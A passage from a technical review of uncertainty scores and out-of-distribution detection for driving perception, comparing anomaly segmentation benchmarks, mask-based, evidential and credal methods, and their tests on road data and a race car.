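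A detector can flag every OOD input and still miss most of a network's errors. Suppose a vehicle's network classifies 1,000 objects, of which 10 belong to no known class, and mislabels 40 of the other 990. A perfect OOD detector would flag the 10 unknown objects but miss the other 40 errors, including those caused by the training faults that Hodge and colleagues illustrate with traffic signs.

Label uncertainty is a sensible measure for detecting errors on known classes, because a prediction that splits its probability between two labels is more likely to be wrong. This may explain why nearly all the scores in Wang and colleagues' selective prediction tests worked about equally well. Li and colleagues' objection is weak for errors of this kind.

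An ensemble can miss an unknown object whether its uncertainty is used to detect OOD inputs or to predict errors. If three networks have no class for deer, any label they give a deer is wrong, so an error predictor has to flag it just as an OOD detector does. When the networks agree on "car", their agreement helps neither monitor. Training a separate network to predict errors doesn't solve this, because that network learns from recorded errors. If the recordings contain no deer, its training doesn't determine how it will respond to one. Error prediction is the better goal for judging a monitor, but it doesn't supply the missing information about unfamiliar objects.

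### Deliberate manipulation

All these methods assume that nobody is trying to deceive the monitor. Attackers can change the label a classifier assigns by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. The same kind of network computes an uncertainty score from the same image, so an attacker can target the score in the same way. Raising the score for an ordinary pedestrian would cause a false alarm, and lowering it for an unknown object would prevent the monitor from raising a justified alarm.

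Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested networks that output a Dirichlet distribution, as evidential networks do. Under adversarial attack, the uncertainty estimates no longer reliably separated correct from incorrect predictions or familiar from OOD inputs. They were also unreliable for detecting the attack itself.

Adversarial training, which includes manipulated examples in the training data, helped only slightly. Median smoothing helped considerably more. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the median result, which a small manipulation cannot move very far. However, these networks' main practical advantage over ensembles is that they need only one pass per image, and median smoothing removes that advantage because it needs many.

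## How well do uncertainty scores find unknown objects in road scenes?

The usual uncertainty scores (softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles) are poor at finding unknown objects in camera images. Methods that train on images with objects pasted in, or that divide the image into masks before classifying it, do much better. On LiDAR scans, every method in the most recent comparison still produces far more false alarms than correct detections. This task, anomaly segmentation, means marking the pixels or LiDAR points that belong to none of the classes the network was trained to recognize. The evidence comes from recorded road scenes, but in many of them researchers placed the unknown objects on the road.

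### What the benchmarks count as unknown

In the camera benchmarks, networks learn the 19 Cityscapes classes, and any object outside them counts as unknown. Pinggera and colleagues released one of these benchmarks, Lost and Found, in 2016. It shows streets where they had placed small objects such as boxes and tyres. Huang and colleagues note that it was made for detecting small obstacles, but that the nine new objects in its test images also make it suitable for anomaly segmentation.

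Fishyscapes has two parts. One contains 375 Lost and Found images with more careful labels; 100 of the images are public and 275 are hidden. The other, called Static, contains Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from a general photograph collection.

SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark of Chan and colleagues, has 100 test images for anomalies anywhere in the scene and 327 for obstacles on the road. The test labels are hidden, but 10 more anomaly images and 30 more obstacle images have public labels. Several recent papers, including Yan and Elger's *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), report results on these small public sets. Those results are not comparable with results on the test images. For example, maximum softmax, which flags pixels whose most probable class has a low probability, has an average precision (AUPRC) of 40%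 on the ten public anomaly images in Yan and Elger's table, but 28% in the test results in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026).

Spotting the Unexpected, from 2025, was among the first real LiDAR datasets for finding unknown objects in road scenes. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, October 2026) reports that it covers only clear daytime driving. The DriveOSS dataset, introduced in that paper, contains 12,661 scans from 52 drives, some at night or in rain or snow. Its unknown objects include ladders, shopping carts, office chairs and garbage bags. The researchers placed some of these on or beside the road and came across others while driving.

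An object counts as an outlier in DriveOSS only if it belongs to none of the 19 known classes and lies on or right next to the drivable surface. The evaluation ignores permanent fixtures away from the road, such as benches and bus shelters. This rule suits driving better than one based on class alone, but a detector loses no points for flagging those fixtures as outliers.

### Results by family of method

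The table combines results from Brosch and colleagues, Yan and Elger, and *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* by Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025). Average precision and FPR95 are for Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The last two columns give the F1 score on SegmentMeIfYouCan. This score counts whole regions instead of pixels and is high only if the detector finds most of the unknown objects and raises few false alarms. All values are percentages.

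| Method | Family | Average precision | FPR95 | F1, anomalies | F1, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | One ordinary network | 15.8 | 36.1 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Several passes | 14.4 | 47.8 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Ensemble | Several networks | 0.3 | 90.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Feature distance | 32.9 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Wasserstein evidential | Evidential | 18.0 | 44.3 | 12.4 | 2.8 |
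| Maximised entropy | Pasted-in outliers | 41.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 48.5 |
| Residual pattern learning | Pasted-in outliers | 70.6 | 2.5 | 30.2 | 56.7 |
| Rejected by All | Masks and outliers | 70.8 | 6.3 | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Masks and outliers | 69.4 | 9.2 | 48.6 | 69.8 |
| Rejected by All with Segment Anything | Masks, outliers and a pretrained vision model | 76.1 | 3.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| Road polygon with CLIP | Masks and a vision-language model | 75.0 | 11.2 | – | – |

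The networks differ from row to row, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gap on obstacles is much larger, with F1 below 10% for the first five methods and between 48% and 70% for the others with a result.

The ensemble's average precision of 0.3% is surprising, since in image classification an ensemble usually detects unfamiliar inputs better than one network. For both the ensemble and dropout, Brosch and colleagues report the same region scores as Zheng and colleagues, so both papers probably copied them from the benchmark's early results. Neither paper describes how the ensemble worked. The figures show that one early ensemble failed on these images, but they are weak evidence of how an ensemble of current networks would do.

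### Edges and distant objects

Entropy is high wherever the correct label is ambiguous, which in a street scene is mostly at the edges of objects. A pixel on the outline of a parked car covers part of the car and part of the road, so two annotators might label it differently. The best available prediction may be 50% for each class, which gives an entropy of 1 bit.

Scores based on disagreement between networks have the same problem. Suppose two networks place the car's edge two pixels apart, and each is certain on both sides of its own edge. In the strip between the two edges, one network assigns 100% to car and the other assigns 100% to road. The mutual information there is 1 bit, compared with only 0.35 bits for the unfamiliar object in the running example, and a credal wrapper would give "car" an interval from 0 to 1.

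Edge pixels make up a larger share of a distant object than of a near one. If a camera's focal length is 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide spans 180 pixels at 20 metres and 18 pixels at 200 metres. If the outermost two pixels on every side of a square object that wide were uncertain, they would cover about 4% of it at 20 metres and 40% at 200 metres. The distant object's class is also harder to recognise from so few pixels.

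Edge pixels make up a small share of an image but can greatly outnumber the pixels of an unknown object. If a Cityscapes image of 2.1 million pixels contains a 600-pixel mattress, and 14,000 edge pixels on the outlines of parked cars all score higher than the mattress, FPR95 is only 0.7%, which looks excellent. Average precision is about 2%, because any threshold low enough to detect the mattress also flags those outlines.

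Published evidence on where false alarms occur consists mostly of example images. In Zheng and colleagues' images, residual pattern learning falsely marks object boundaries, and both it and Rejected by All falsely mark roadside vegetation and distant buildings. *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) shows maximum softmax and Mask2Anomaly giving high scores to trees and sky. It also describes an earlier method, standardised max logits, which includes a step to suppress scores along boundaries. None of these examples uses entropy or an ensemble, so the explanation for those two scores is based on how they work, not on a count of false alarms.

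### Training on pasted-in objects

Developers apply outlier exposure to road scenes by cutting objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasting them onto Cityscapes images. They use only objects from classes that Cityscapes lacks. The maximised-entropy method trains the network to assign equal probabilities to all 19 classes on the pasted pixels, as outlier exposure does for whole images.

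Other methods in this family use the pasted pixels differently. According to Yan and Elger, PEBAL adds a class for abstaining and trains the network to give pasted pixels a high energy score. Residual pattern learning leaves the segmentation network unchanged and trains an additional network to detect unusual patterns, which limits the loss of accuracy on known classes.

A network trained this way might learn to recognise pasting rather than unfamiliar objects. PEBAL's results are consistent with this. In Yan and Elger's tables, its average precision is 92% on Fishyscapes Static, whose objects are also pasted in, but 59% on the real images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found and 10% on the 30 public obstacle images. Residual pattern learning transferred much better, with 92%, 71% and 97% on the same three sets, so the problem may depend on the method.

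COCO also contains many animals and furniture items, so a test image with a cow on the road may show a kind of object that was pasted into the training images as an outlier. For methods trained this way, the benchmarks partly measure how well the network recognises objects it was trained to reject, but a vehicle will also encounter objects that COCO lacks.

### Masks that no class claims

An ordinary segmentation network classifies every pixel separately. A mask-based network such as Mask2Former first proposes regions, typically 100 of them. Each mask $i$ has a value $m_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel $x$, and a probability $c_{i,k}$ for every class $k$. It can also put its probability on "no object". The support for a class at a pixel adds up the contributions of all masks:

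$$y_k(x) = \sum_i c_{i,k}\, m_i(x).$$

Rejected by All, which Nayal and colleagues introduced in 2023, flags a pixel if no known class has much support there. Zheng and colleagues give its score as

$$s(x) = 1 - \sum_k \sigma\big(y_k(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ rescales the support for each class. The table shows three invented pixels, leaving out $\sigma$ for simplicity.

| Pixel | Support for car | Support for road | Score |
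|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a car | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Edge between car and road | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mattress | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The edge pixel has an entropy of 1 bit, but its score is 0 because the two known classes account for it completely. The mattress gets a high score because the masks, unlike a softmax, need not assign it to any known class. Zheng and colleagues mention softmax as one possible choice for $\sigma$, but it would make the sum 1 at every pixel, so the score would always be 0. A function that treats each class separately, such as the hyperbolic tangent, avoids this.

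Rejected by All fails when a mask of a known class covers the object. Zheng and colleagues show damaged tyres that it marks only in part, because some of their pixels resemble the background. If a mask labelled "car" covered the whole deer, the score would be close to 0. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members agree on a wrong label.

Mask-based networks achieve much of the improvement even without training on outliers. In Yan and Elger's comparison on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, maximum softmax had an average precision of 6%. Rejected by All, a mask-based method, reached 61% without outlier training and 71% with it. Outlier training also lowered its FPR95 from 10.6% to 6.3%. But mask-based networks are also newer, and many use a more powerful transformer to extract features, so the masks may not explain all of the improvement.

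The same uncertainty score can perform very differently on different networks. Gao and colleagues tested several scores on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 internet images, using Mask2Anomaly, a mask-based network trained with pasted-in outliers. Maximum softmax had an average precision of 67.9%, compared with 20.6% on the same images in Zheng and colleagues' table, presumably with an older network. The largest logit reached 79.7%, slightly better than the 79.5% of Mask2Anomaly's own score. Entropy reached only 15.4%, possibly because it is meant for class values that add up to 1, and values computed from masks need not.

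### Adding a pretrained vision model

Yan and Elger use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check objects that a mask-based network has not identified. Their method needs no retraining and no outlier images. It takes the road mask, fills in its outline and treats any gap in the original mask as a possible unknown object. It then crops each gap from the image and uses CLIP to compare the crop with 19 descriptions, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". The gap gets a low anomaly score of 0.05 if one of the known classes scores above 80%, and 0.99 otherwise.

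CLIP uses a softmax to turn its comparisons into percentages that add up to 100, so with only 19 descriptions, a deer could again be labeled "car" with high confidence. Yan and Elger therefore also tried adding general descriptions, such as "something unusual in a driving scene", which could receive some of that probability instead. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this raised average precision from 67.4% to 75.0%.

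The researchers started from Maskomaly, an earlier method that also works on the masks of a trained network. In their own run, Maskomaly reached only 17.2% on those images, so most of the gain came from looking for gaps in the road. The gain was much smaller on RoadAnomaly, from 73.2% to 75.6%, and average precision fell by about a point on the ten public anomaly images. Searching the road surface helps with small objects in the lane but does little for larger objects elsewhere. The new method identifies the road by its mask's position in the network's list of 100, so an engineer would probably have to find the right mask again after retraining.

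Gao and colleagues use the language part of CLIP inside the segmentation network. They turn descriptions of the known classes into a second set of class scores and average these with the original scores, mainly to reduce false alarms on trees and sky. On RoadAnomaly, this raised average precision from 79.7% with the largest logit to 82.7%. On the public SegmentMeIfYouCan images, the two methods gave identical results. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the paper reports about 1% for every method, including Mask2Anomaly, for which other papers report about 69%. The 1% figures probably come from an evaluation error.

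Zheng and colleagues add the Segment Anything Model to their system. This large pretrained network outlines objects without using language. They give it the scores from Rejected by All and the road's location, to mark whole objects and suppress alarms outside the drivable area. F1 on anomalies rose from 46.8% to 61.5%, the clearest improvement in the table from adding a pretrained model.

It also doubled the processing time, from 0.18 to 0.37 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. Zheng and colleagues consider this suitable for real-time use. The system would process fewer than three images per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about five metres in 0.37 seconds. A smaller version of the model took 0.27 seconds and kept part of the gain.

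### Evidential uncertainty with a Wasserstein loss

Of the methods tested on these benchmarks, evidential segmentation is the most similar to credal methods, because it outputs a Dirichlet distribution for every pixel, which represents many candidate distributions, as a credal set does. In October 2026, Brosch and colleagues tested a version that uses vacuity as its anomaly score and replaces the main part of the usual training loss with a Wasserstein distance.

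This distance is the lowest cost of turning one distribution $\mu$ into another, $\nu$, by moving probability. For order $q$,

$$W_q(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\min_{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d(a,b)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q},$$

where $\gamma$ is a plan for moving the probability and $d(a,b)$ is the cost of moving it from $a$ to $b$. If every wrong class is equally far from the right one, the first-order loss is simply $1 - p_y$, the probability that the network assigns to wrong classes. Higher orders give large discrepancies more weight. A cost of 0.9 counts nine times as much as a cost of 0.1 at order 1, but 81 times as much at order 2 and 729 times as much at order 3.

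The version in the main comparison uses order 2. It adds a squared-error term and a Dice term, which rewards overlap between predicted and labelled regions, and leaves out the penalty that pulls evidence towards zero. On familiar pixels, the network has to produce a lot of evidence, because with 19 classes it needs 161 units for the right class to reach a probability of 90%. But no part of this loss rewards low evidence, so the training does not determine how much evidence the network will produce for an unfamiliar object such as a mattress.

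The uncertainty score tested by Brosch and colleagues gave mixed results. On the 100 anomaly images, its average precision was 57.9%, compared with 30.0% for softmax entropy and 28.9% for Monte Carlo dropout. On the obstacle images it was 7.1%, compared with 28.4% for entropy, which contradicts their conclusion that the gains are particularly clear on those images. On Lost and Found, the score had higher average precision than entropy (62.9% against 47.1%) but also a higher false-positive rate at 95% recall (49.0% against 21.6%).

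The scores also depend heavily on the training settings. With weights of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 for the Dice term, average precision on Lost and Found was 47.5%, 62.9% and 27.4%. The main comparison uses 0.75. With the SegFormer transformer network and order 3, the best results were 64.5% on anomalies and 42.1% on obstacles. These are probably optimistic, because Brosch and colleagues tried many settings on the same benchmarks. The appendix repeats the first-order results for Lost and Found and the obstacle images under the headings of the other two datasets, which looks like a copying error.

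Evidential training made both networks worse at their main task, which is assigning a class to each pixel. This is usually measured by mean intersection over union (mean IoU). For each class, the number of pixels that the prediction and the label share is divided by the number that either covers, and the results are averaged over the classes. The older DeepLabV3+ network's mean IoU fell from 80.1% with ordinary training to an average of 56.1% with order 2, and the best order-2 setting reached 62.7%. SegFormer lost about 3.4 points. An engineer who chose the older network for its average precision on anomalies would therefore get a much less accurate map of roads, cars and pedestrians.

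SegFormer also gave about 12% of pixels the maximum vacuity at first, even when the predicted class was sensible. The network computes evidence by setting negative logits to zero, and all the logits for these pixels were negative, so they had no evidence. Brosch and colleagues fixed this with a smoother function that always yields some evidence. Without that change, a monitor would have flagged these pixels because of the scale of their logits.

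### LiDAR points

LiDAR scans contain far fewer measurements than images, and the DriveOSS test scans average about 300 outlier points each. Yan and colleagues trained several networks on known classes only and combined them with different scores. Mosco and colleagues' 2026 method, LIDO, instead computes its score from the network's internal features. All values in the table are percentages.

| Network and score | AUROC | Average precision | FPR95 |
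|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former, entropy | 26.6 | 0.4 | 99.6 |
| P3Former, Rejected by All | 89.8 | 3.5 | 45.9 |
| LCPS, entropy | 79.8 | 1.4 | 47.0 |
| LCPS, Rejected by All | 50.7 | 0.4 | 96.2 |
| Mask4Former3D, entropy | 78.4 | 11.0 | 98.7 |
| Mask4Former3D, Rejected by All | 67.9 | 12.6 | 100.0 |
| LIDO | 91.7 | 4.4 | 32.7 |

No score works well with every network. With P3Former, entropy does far worse than guessing because the network's predictions are usually more confident for unknown objects than for known ones. Rejected by All ranks points very well with P3Former but no better than guessing with LCPS.

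Mask4Former3D has the highest average precision, but its FPR95 is nearly 100%, so catching 95% of the outlier points would mean flagging almost the entire scan. Its top-ranked points include many real outliers, but at least 5% of outlier points score about as low as the most ordinary points in the scene. It may miss whole objects, possibly because masks of known classes cover them.

Yan and colleagues also set a threshold that caught 95% of the outlier points in the validation scans and applied it to the test scans. LIDO had the highest IoU for outliers, 1.07%, which means roughly 90 false alarms for every outlier point it found. The false alarms also removed many correct labels, lowering LIDO's mean IoU for known classes from 41% to 23%.

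Adding camera images to LiDAR did not reliably improve the detection of unknown objects. A version of Mask4Former3D with camera images recognised known classes better in familiar scenes, with a mean IoU of 48%, compared with 35% for LiDAR alone. But on the test scans, its AUROC for entropy was 67%, compared with 78% for LiDAR alone.

The overall figures are a poor guide to performance in bad weather, even though DriveOSS includes it. Clear-weather drives supply 77% of the outlier points in the test set, and night drives under 4%. A detector could miss most objects at night with little effect on its average precision. The test scans also come from new routes, and every network recognised known classes less well on them than on the validation scans without outliers. Some of the false alarms may therefore come from unfamiliar surroundings.

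### New cities and cameras

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested the effect of unfamiliar surroundings without any unknown objects. They ran three Cityscapes-trained networks on images from other places and cameras, using the same 19 classes. A monitor computed the Mahalanobis distance between each pixel's output probabilities and the typical outputs for its predicted class, and rejected pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold.

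The paper sets two example requirements. The risk, defined as 1 minus the IoU on accepted pixels, should not exceed 15%, and the network should still label at least half of the pixels. The table gives the range across the three networks. AUROC measures how well the distance separates correct pixels from wrong ones.

| Images | IoU before rejection (%) | AUROC (%) | Pixels labelled at 15% risk (%) |
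|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation, Germany | 80–82 | 88–89 | 98–99 |
| KITTI-360 validation, Karlsruhe | 71–75 | 72–79 | 46–93 |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 53–69 | 61–69 | 0–43 |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57 | 61–73 | under 1 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57 | 54–69 | under 1 |

The monitor became less reliable where the networks made more errors. On the American images, meeting the risk limit would have required rejecting more than 99% of the pixels. For one network, stricter thresholds even raised the risk on several datasets, because the monitor removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

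These results are optimistic because Henriksson and colleagues fitted the range of thresholds to each test image separately, which they acknowledge would be impossible on a moving vehicle. But the results also overstate the errors, some of which come from differences in labelling rules. A2D2, for instance, has a separate class for drivable cobblestones. Henriksson and colleagues also point out that rejecting a pixel does not remove the danger, since the vehicle still has to decide how to proceed.

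### No credal results on these benchmarks

None of these comparisons includes a credal method, although researchers have tried credal methods on other driving tasks. It therefore remains untested whether the good results for credal sets on small photographs carry over to finding unknown objects in road scenes.

Computing time does not fully explain the gap. The credal wrapper's entropy difference would be far too slow for segmentation, but the simple upper bound on maximum mean imprecision, 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, would not. With five networks and 19 classes, computing this bound requires reading 95 numbers per pixel, which would take much less time than running the five networks on every frame.

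Object edges would probably cause more trouble. In the strip where two networks disagree about the outline of a car, the lower probabilities of car and road are both 0, so the score reaches its maximum of 1. But if both networks confidently label a mattress on the road as road, its score is close to 0.

A credal wrapper around several mask-based networks might do better, but it would need adjusting because support from masks need not add up to 1. One could assign the missing support to an additional class, "none of these", and use the lower probability of that class as the score. If no network covered the mattress with a mask, this score would be high, while the edge of a car would score close to 0. But if even one network wrongly covered the mattress, the score could be too low to raise an alarm. Using the upper probability instead would raise an alarm when any one network left the object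 uncovered, but it would also produce more false alarms.

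## What happened when credal methods were tried on driving data and on a vehicle?

Three studies of driving tasks report improvements from credal methods, but none shows that the credal set itself helps a vehicle detect unfamiliar inputs. A race car with a random-set network slowed down on a confusing course, but its speed depended on the entropy of a single distribution rather than on the credal set. On annotated road scenes, using the width of the credal set to detect unseen classes of road user worked worse than guessing. In a racing simulator, the regions predicted by a credal Bayesian method contained a car's future path more often than those predicted by an ensemble, possibly because the credal method's regions were larger. None of the studies tested the detection of unknown objects in camera images or LiDAR scans.

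### A race car that slows down when it is unsure

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, added a random-set network to the software of a driverless car that competes in Formula Student, a student engineering competition. Coloured cones mark the track. One network finds the cones in camera images, LiDAR helps to locate them, and a planner works out a path and a speed. The random-set network runs alongside this system and assigns each camera image to one of seven road layouts: straight, or an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. A turn is easy if the track deviates from the car's heading by 15 to 35 degrees, medium up to 60 degrees and hard beyond that.

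Recordings from Silverstone and university test tracks provided 919 labelled images, 184 of them for testing. Another 268 images, used only for testing, show randomly placed cones, fallen cones or layouts where the intended direction is unclear. The cones in these images are familiar and only their arrangement is unusual. The images often have no correct label, as with an object of an unknown class.

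The random-set network classified 139 of the 184 ordinary test images correctly (75.54%), compared with 125 (67.93%) for a plain network and 104 (56.52%) for an approximate Bayesian one. With so few images, each accuracy has a standard error of more than three percentage points, so the lead of 14 images over the plain network is suggestive but not conclusive. The images also came from recordings sampled five times a second, so neighbouring ones can be almost identical. The paper does not report whether images from the same drive could be in both the training and test sets. Such overlap would make all three accuracies look better than they are.

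In most of its errors, the random-set network confused neighbouring classes, such as an easy and a medium turn to the same side. When Manchingal and colleagues made the task easier by merging the turns into "left" and "right", the random-set network's accuracy rose to 87.5% and the plain network's to 81.1%.

The car's speed depends on the entropy of the pignistic probability, the single distribution at the centre of the credal set. The last column of the table shows what each range means if the six less probable layouts share the remaining probability equally.

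| Entropy (bits) | Share of the planner's speed | Probability of the top layout |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% | Above 53% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% | 50% to 53% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% | 46% to 50% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% | 36% to 46% |
| 2.6 or more | Stop | Below 36% |

The entropy values must be in bits. The paper once mentions an entropy of about 2.5 nats, but the maximum for seven classes is 1.95 nats, or 2.81 bits.

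On an ordinary course, the car followed the planner's speed closely for about 35 seconds. Entropy then exceeded 2.6 at isolated moments, and in clusters after about 50 seconds. The speed command fell almost to zero several times. On a second course with random and fallen cones, entropy exceeded 2.6 during much of the drive, and the command stayed far below the planner's request.

### Did the credal set make the difference?

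The speed rule measures total uncertainty and does not account for the width of the credal set. The car would stop if the network put all its belief mass on the group of all seven layouts, in which case the credal set would contain every distribution over them. It would also stop if the network put one seventh of the mass on each single layout, even though the set would then contain only the uniform distribution, because the pignistic probability is uniform in both cases.

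This is defensible for choosing a speed, because a car that does not know which way the track turns should slow down whatever the reason. But entropy can be computed from any classifier's predictions, so the same rule could run on the plain network. Manchingal and colleagues did not test that or compare the random-set network with an ensemble. They judge from a histogram that the random-set network's entropy best separates ordinary from confusing images. They report no AUROC for the 268 confusing images, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

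The rule also permits full speed in some dangerous cases. If the network assigns 50% to a hard left and 50% to a hard right, the entropy is 1 bit. Four equally probable layouts give 2 bits, which is still below the first threshold. Six give 2.58 bits, just below the threshold for stopping. The paper does not explain how the team chose the thresholds. If they chose them after seeing the entropies from these two courses, the drives demonstrate the rule but do not independently test it.

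The near-stops on the ordinary course are hard to interpret. Manchingal and colleagues describe them as well-targeted caution in tight or ambiguous sections, but they do not report whether the network was wrong there or whether the planner's speed would have been unsafe. They also give no lap times or counts of cones hit. Their description of the isolated entropy peaks does not quite match the throttle rule, because they report slight slowdowns where an entropy above 2.6 should have cut the throttle completely.

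The design sensibly allows the random-set network only to reduce the requested speed. If the network is confidently wrong about a hard turn, the car loses that extra protection, but the error doesn't directly cause a dangerous command. The car goes as fast as it would have without the network, and the planner still uses the cones to steer.

The paper also tested how entropy changes as the network learns. Manchingal and colleagues started with five labelled images per class and repeatedly added the images the network was most uncertain about. In the version that kept the classes the same size, the random-set network's entropy fell from about 2.5 bits to below 1.5 as the training set grew. The plain network's entropy started below 0.5 bits, although its accuracy was still poor. This is some evidence that the random-set network is less overconfident when it has seen little data. But entropy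 also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so the fall does not measure epistemic uncertainty alone.

In the same experiment, the random-set network reached about 75% accuracy with 140 labelled images and later levelled off near 78%, above the 75.54% from the main comparison, so differences of two or three points between training runs seem normal for this dataset. None of the experiments compared selecting uncertain images with selecting images at random, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty score helped the network learn.

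### Unseen classes of road user

*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) uses graph neural networks to classify road users from descriptions of a scene instead of pixels. A graph neural network represents each object as a node and updates each node's features using those of the nodes connected to it. In this paper, each video frame has one node for the scene and one for each road user. Edges connect the road users to the scene and link each road user's nodes across frames.

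The road scenes come from ROAD, a dataset of annotated driving videos with ten classes of road user, and from eight classes in nuScenes. In ROAD, a node's features include the size and position of the object's box, its action and its location. Human annotators supplied all of these, so the network does not have to find the object first, whereas a camera system facing a mattress would have to do so without annotations.

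Woodley and colleagues withheld the labels of two classes in each dataset during training and tested whether objects of those classes received higher uncertainty scores. In a third test, they trained on all ROAD classes and treated every nuScenes object as OOD. The only baseline was a network with the same structure but an ordinary softmax output. Width here means the upper minus the lower probability of the predicted class. Table values are percentages, and accuracy is measured on the classes seen in training.

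| Test | Output | Accuracy | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD, two unseen classes | Softmax | 75.4 | 42.5 | – |
| ROAD, two unseen classes | Random-set | 74.6 | 66.2 | 34.2 |
| nuScenes, two unseen classes | Softmax | 41.8 | 46.3 | – |
| nuScenes, two unseen classes | Random-set | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.1 |
| Trained on ROAD, nuScenes unseen | Softmax | 75.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Trained on ROAD, nuScenes unseen | Random-set | 77.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 |

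The best result was on ROAD, where the random-set output raised the entropy AUROC from 42.5% to 66.2% with almost no loss of accuracy and reduced the calibration error from 0.178 to 0.132. Training a network to output beliefs can therefore improve its ordinary entropy score, as the race-car study also suggests. An AUROC of 66% is still low for a monitor, since an unseen road user would score lower than a familiar one about a third of the time.

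On ROAD, the credal set was wider on average for familiar classes (0.094) than for unseen ones (0.017), the opposite of what detecting unseen classes requires. Woodley and colleagues nevertheless cite the width's AUROC of 34.2% as evidence that belief spreads out for unseen classes. Flagging unusually narrow intervals instead would have raised the AUROC to 65.8%, almost as good as entropy, but nobody could have known in advance to do that.

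Entropy was higher and width was lower for the unseen classes, so the network apparently divided its belief among single classes and assigned little to groups of classes. In a random-set network, that pattern indicates noise or ambiguity rather than ignorance, but the training does not prevent it from occurring for unfamiliar objects.

The nuScenes results suggest that the random-set network had barely learned to assign probabilities. Its average logarithmic penalty was 2.079, which equals $\ln 8$, and its average squared-error penalty was 0.875. A network that gave each of the eight classes a 12.5% probability for every object would get the same two values. The random-set network's 59.3% accuracy could come from tiny differences between the probabilities or from always choosing one common class.

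The average width on nuScenes was also about 2.06, although the gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Training discourages invalid belief masses but does not exclude them, so some masses were probably negative or added up to more than 1. The improvement in the logarithmic penalty, from 7.047 with softmax, therefore mainly means that equal probabilities score better than confident mistakes.

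In the test across datasets, both networks were almost always more certain about nuScenes objects than about familiar ROAD objects. Woodley and colleagues say that the random-set network avoided the complete overconfidence of softmax, but its average entropy on nuScenes was only 0.0000002. ROAD objects have 37 features and nuScenes objects have 10, and it is unclear how the network handled the difference. The result may partly reflect that mismatch rather than unfamiliar traffic.

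Softmax is a weak baseline. The paper also compared random-set networks with ensembles, feature distances and other credal methods on nine graphs unrelated to driving, with mixed results. On a citation network and a set of research papers, the random-set network came within 0.01 points of the best AUROC. On a graph of Reddit posts, its AUROC was 67%, compared with 91% for a method that recalibrates ordinary logits. On a network of patents, it did no better than guessing, while another credal method reached 71%. A similar comparison on ROAD might well change the ranking.

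### Sets of priors and network designs

A credal method can also start from uncertainty about how to build the network. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) begins with several priors over the weights and several likelihoods, which in practice correspond to different network architectures. Three priors and two architectures give six Bayesian networks, each with its own approximate posterior. For a new input, each network predicts a distribution over the possible outputs. The credal set consists of these six distributions and all their mixtures. Bayesian model averaging would instead weight the networks and keep only one mixture.

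The idea resembles credal model averaging, except that each prior is over the weights within a network rather than over which model is correct. Caprio and colleagues say that two to five priors and likelihoods are usually enough. They acknowledge that variational inference could in principle approximate all the posteriors by the same distribution, which would shrink the credal set to a point and hide the uncertainty.

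The experiments never varied the priors and the architecture together, so they tested only part of the method. One version of a medical simulation used several architectures with the same random seed. The image and racing experiments used one architecture and created different priors by training from different random seeds (four for the images). The resulting collection is close to an ordinary ensemble of Bayesian networks, so the main difference from the ensemble baseline is how the method combines the predictions.

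To detect OOD images, Caprio and colleagues scored each image by the highest entropy of any individual network's prediction minus the lowest. This score is a lower bound on the entropy difference of the credal set, because a mixture of the networks' predictions can have higher entropy than any single prediction. In the running example, the score is 0.21 bits instead of 0.43. If three networks were each certain of a different class, the score would be zero, although the exact difference would be 1.58 bits.

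This credal score had a higher AUROC than a single Bayesian network's mutual information score on eleven of twelve pairs of small-image datasets. It beat the better of the single network's two scores, mutual information and aleatoric, on seven of the twelve. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, for example, the aleatoric score reached 90.9%, compared with 85.1% for the credal score.

The method needs a lot of computation. In the image experiments, four networks with 20 weight samples each required 80 passes per image. Wang and colleagues, in their work on credal deep ensembles, said that this kind of method needs about as much computation as an ensemble of Bayesian networks, which limits its practical use. Caprio and colleagues themselves recommend non-Bayesian methods when speed is the priority.

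### Predicting the path of a race car

In the driving experiment, the networks predict a simulated race car's future position from its recent positions, so the credal set contains distributions over a continuous space. For each network, Caprio and colleagues find the smallest region to which it assigns a chosen probability, such as 90%, and then take the union of these regions. Every distribution in the credal set gives the union at least that probability.

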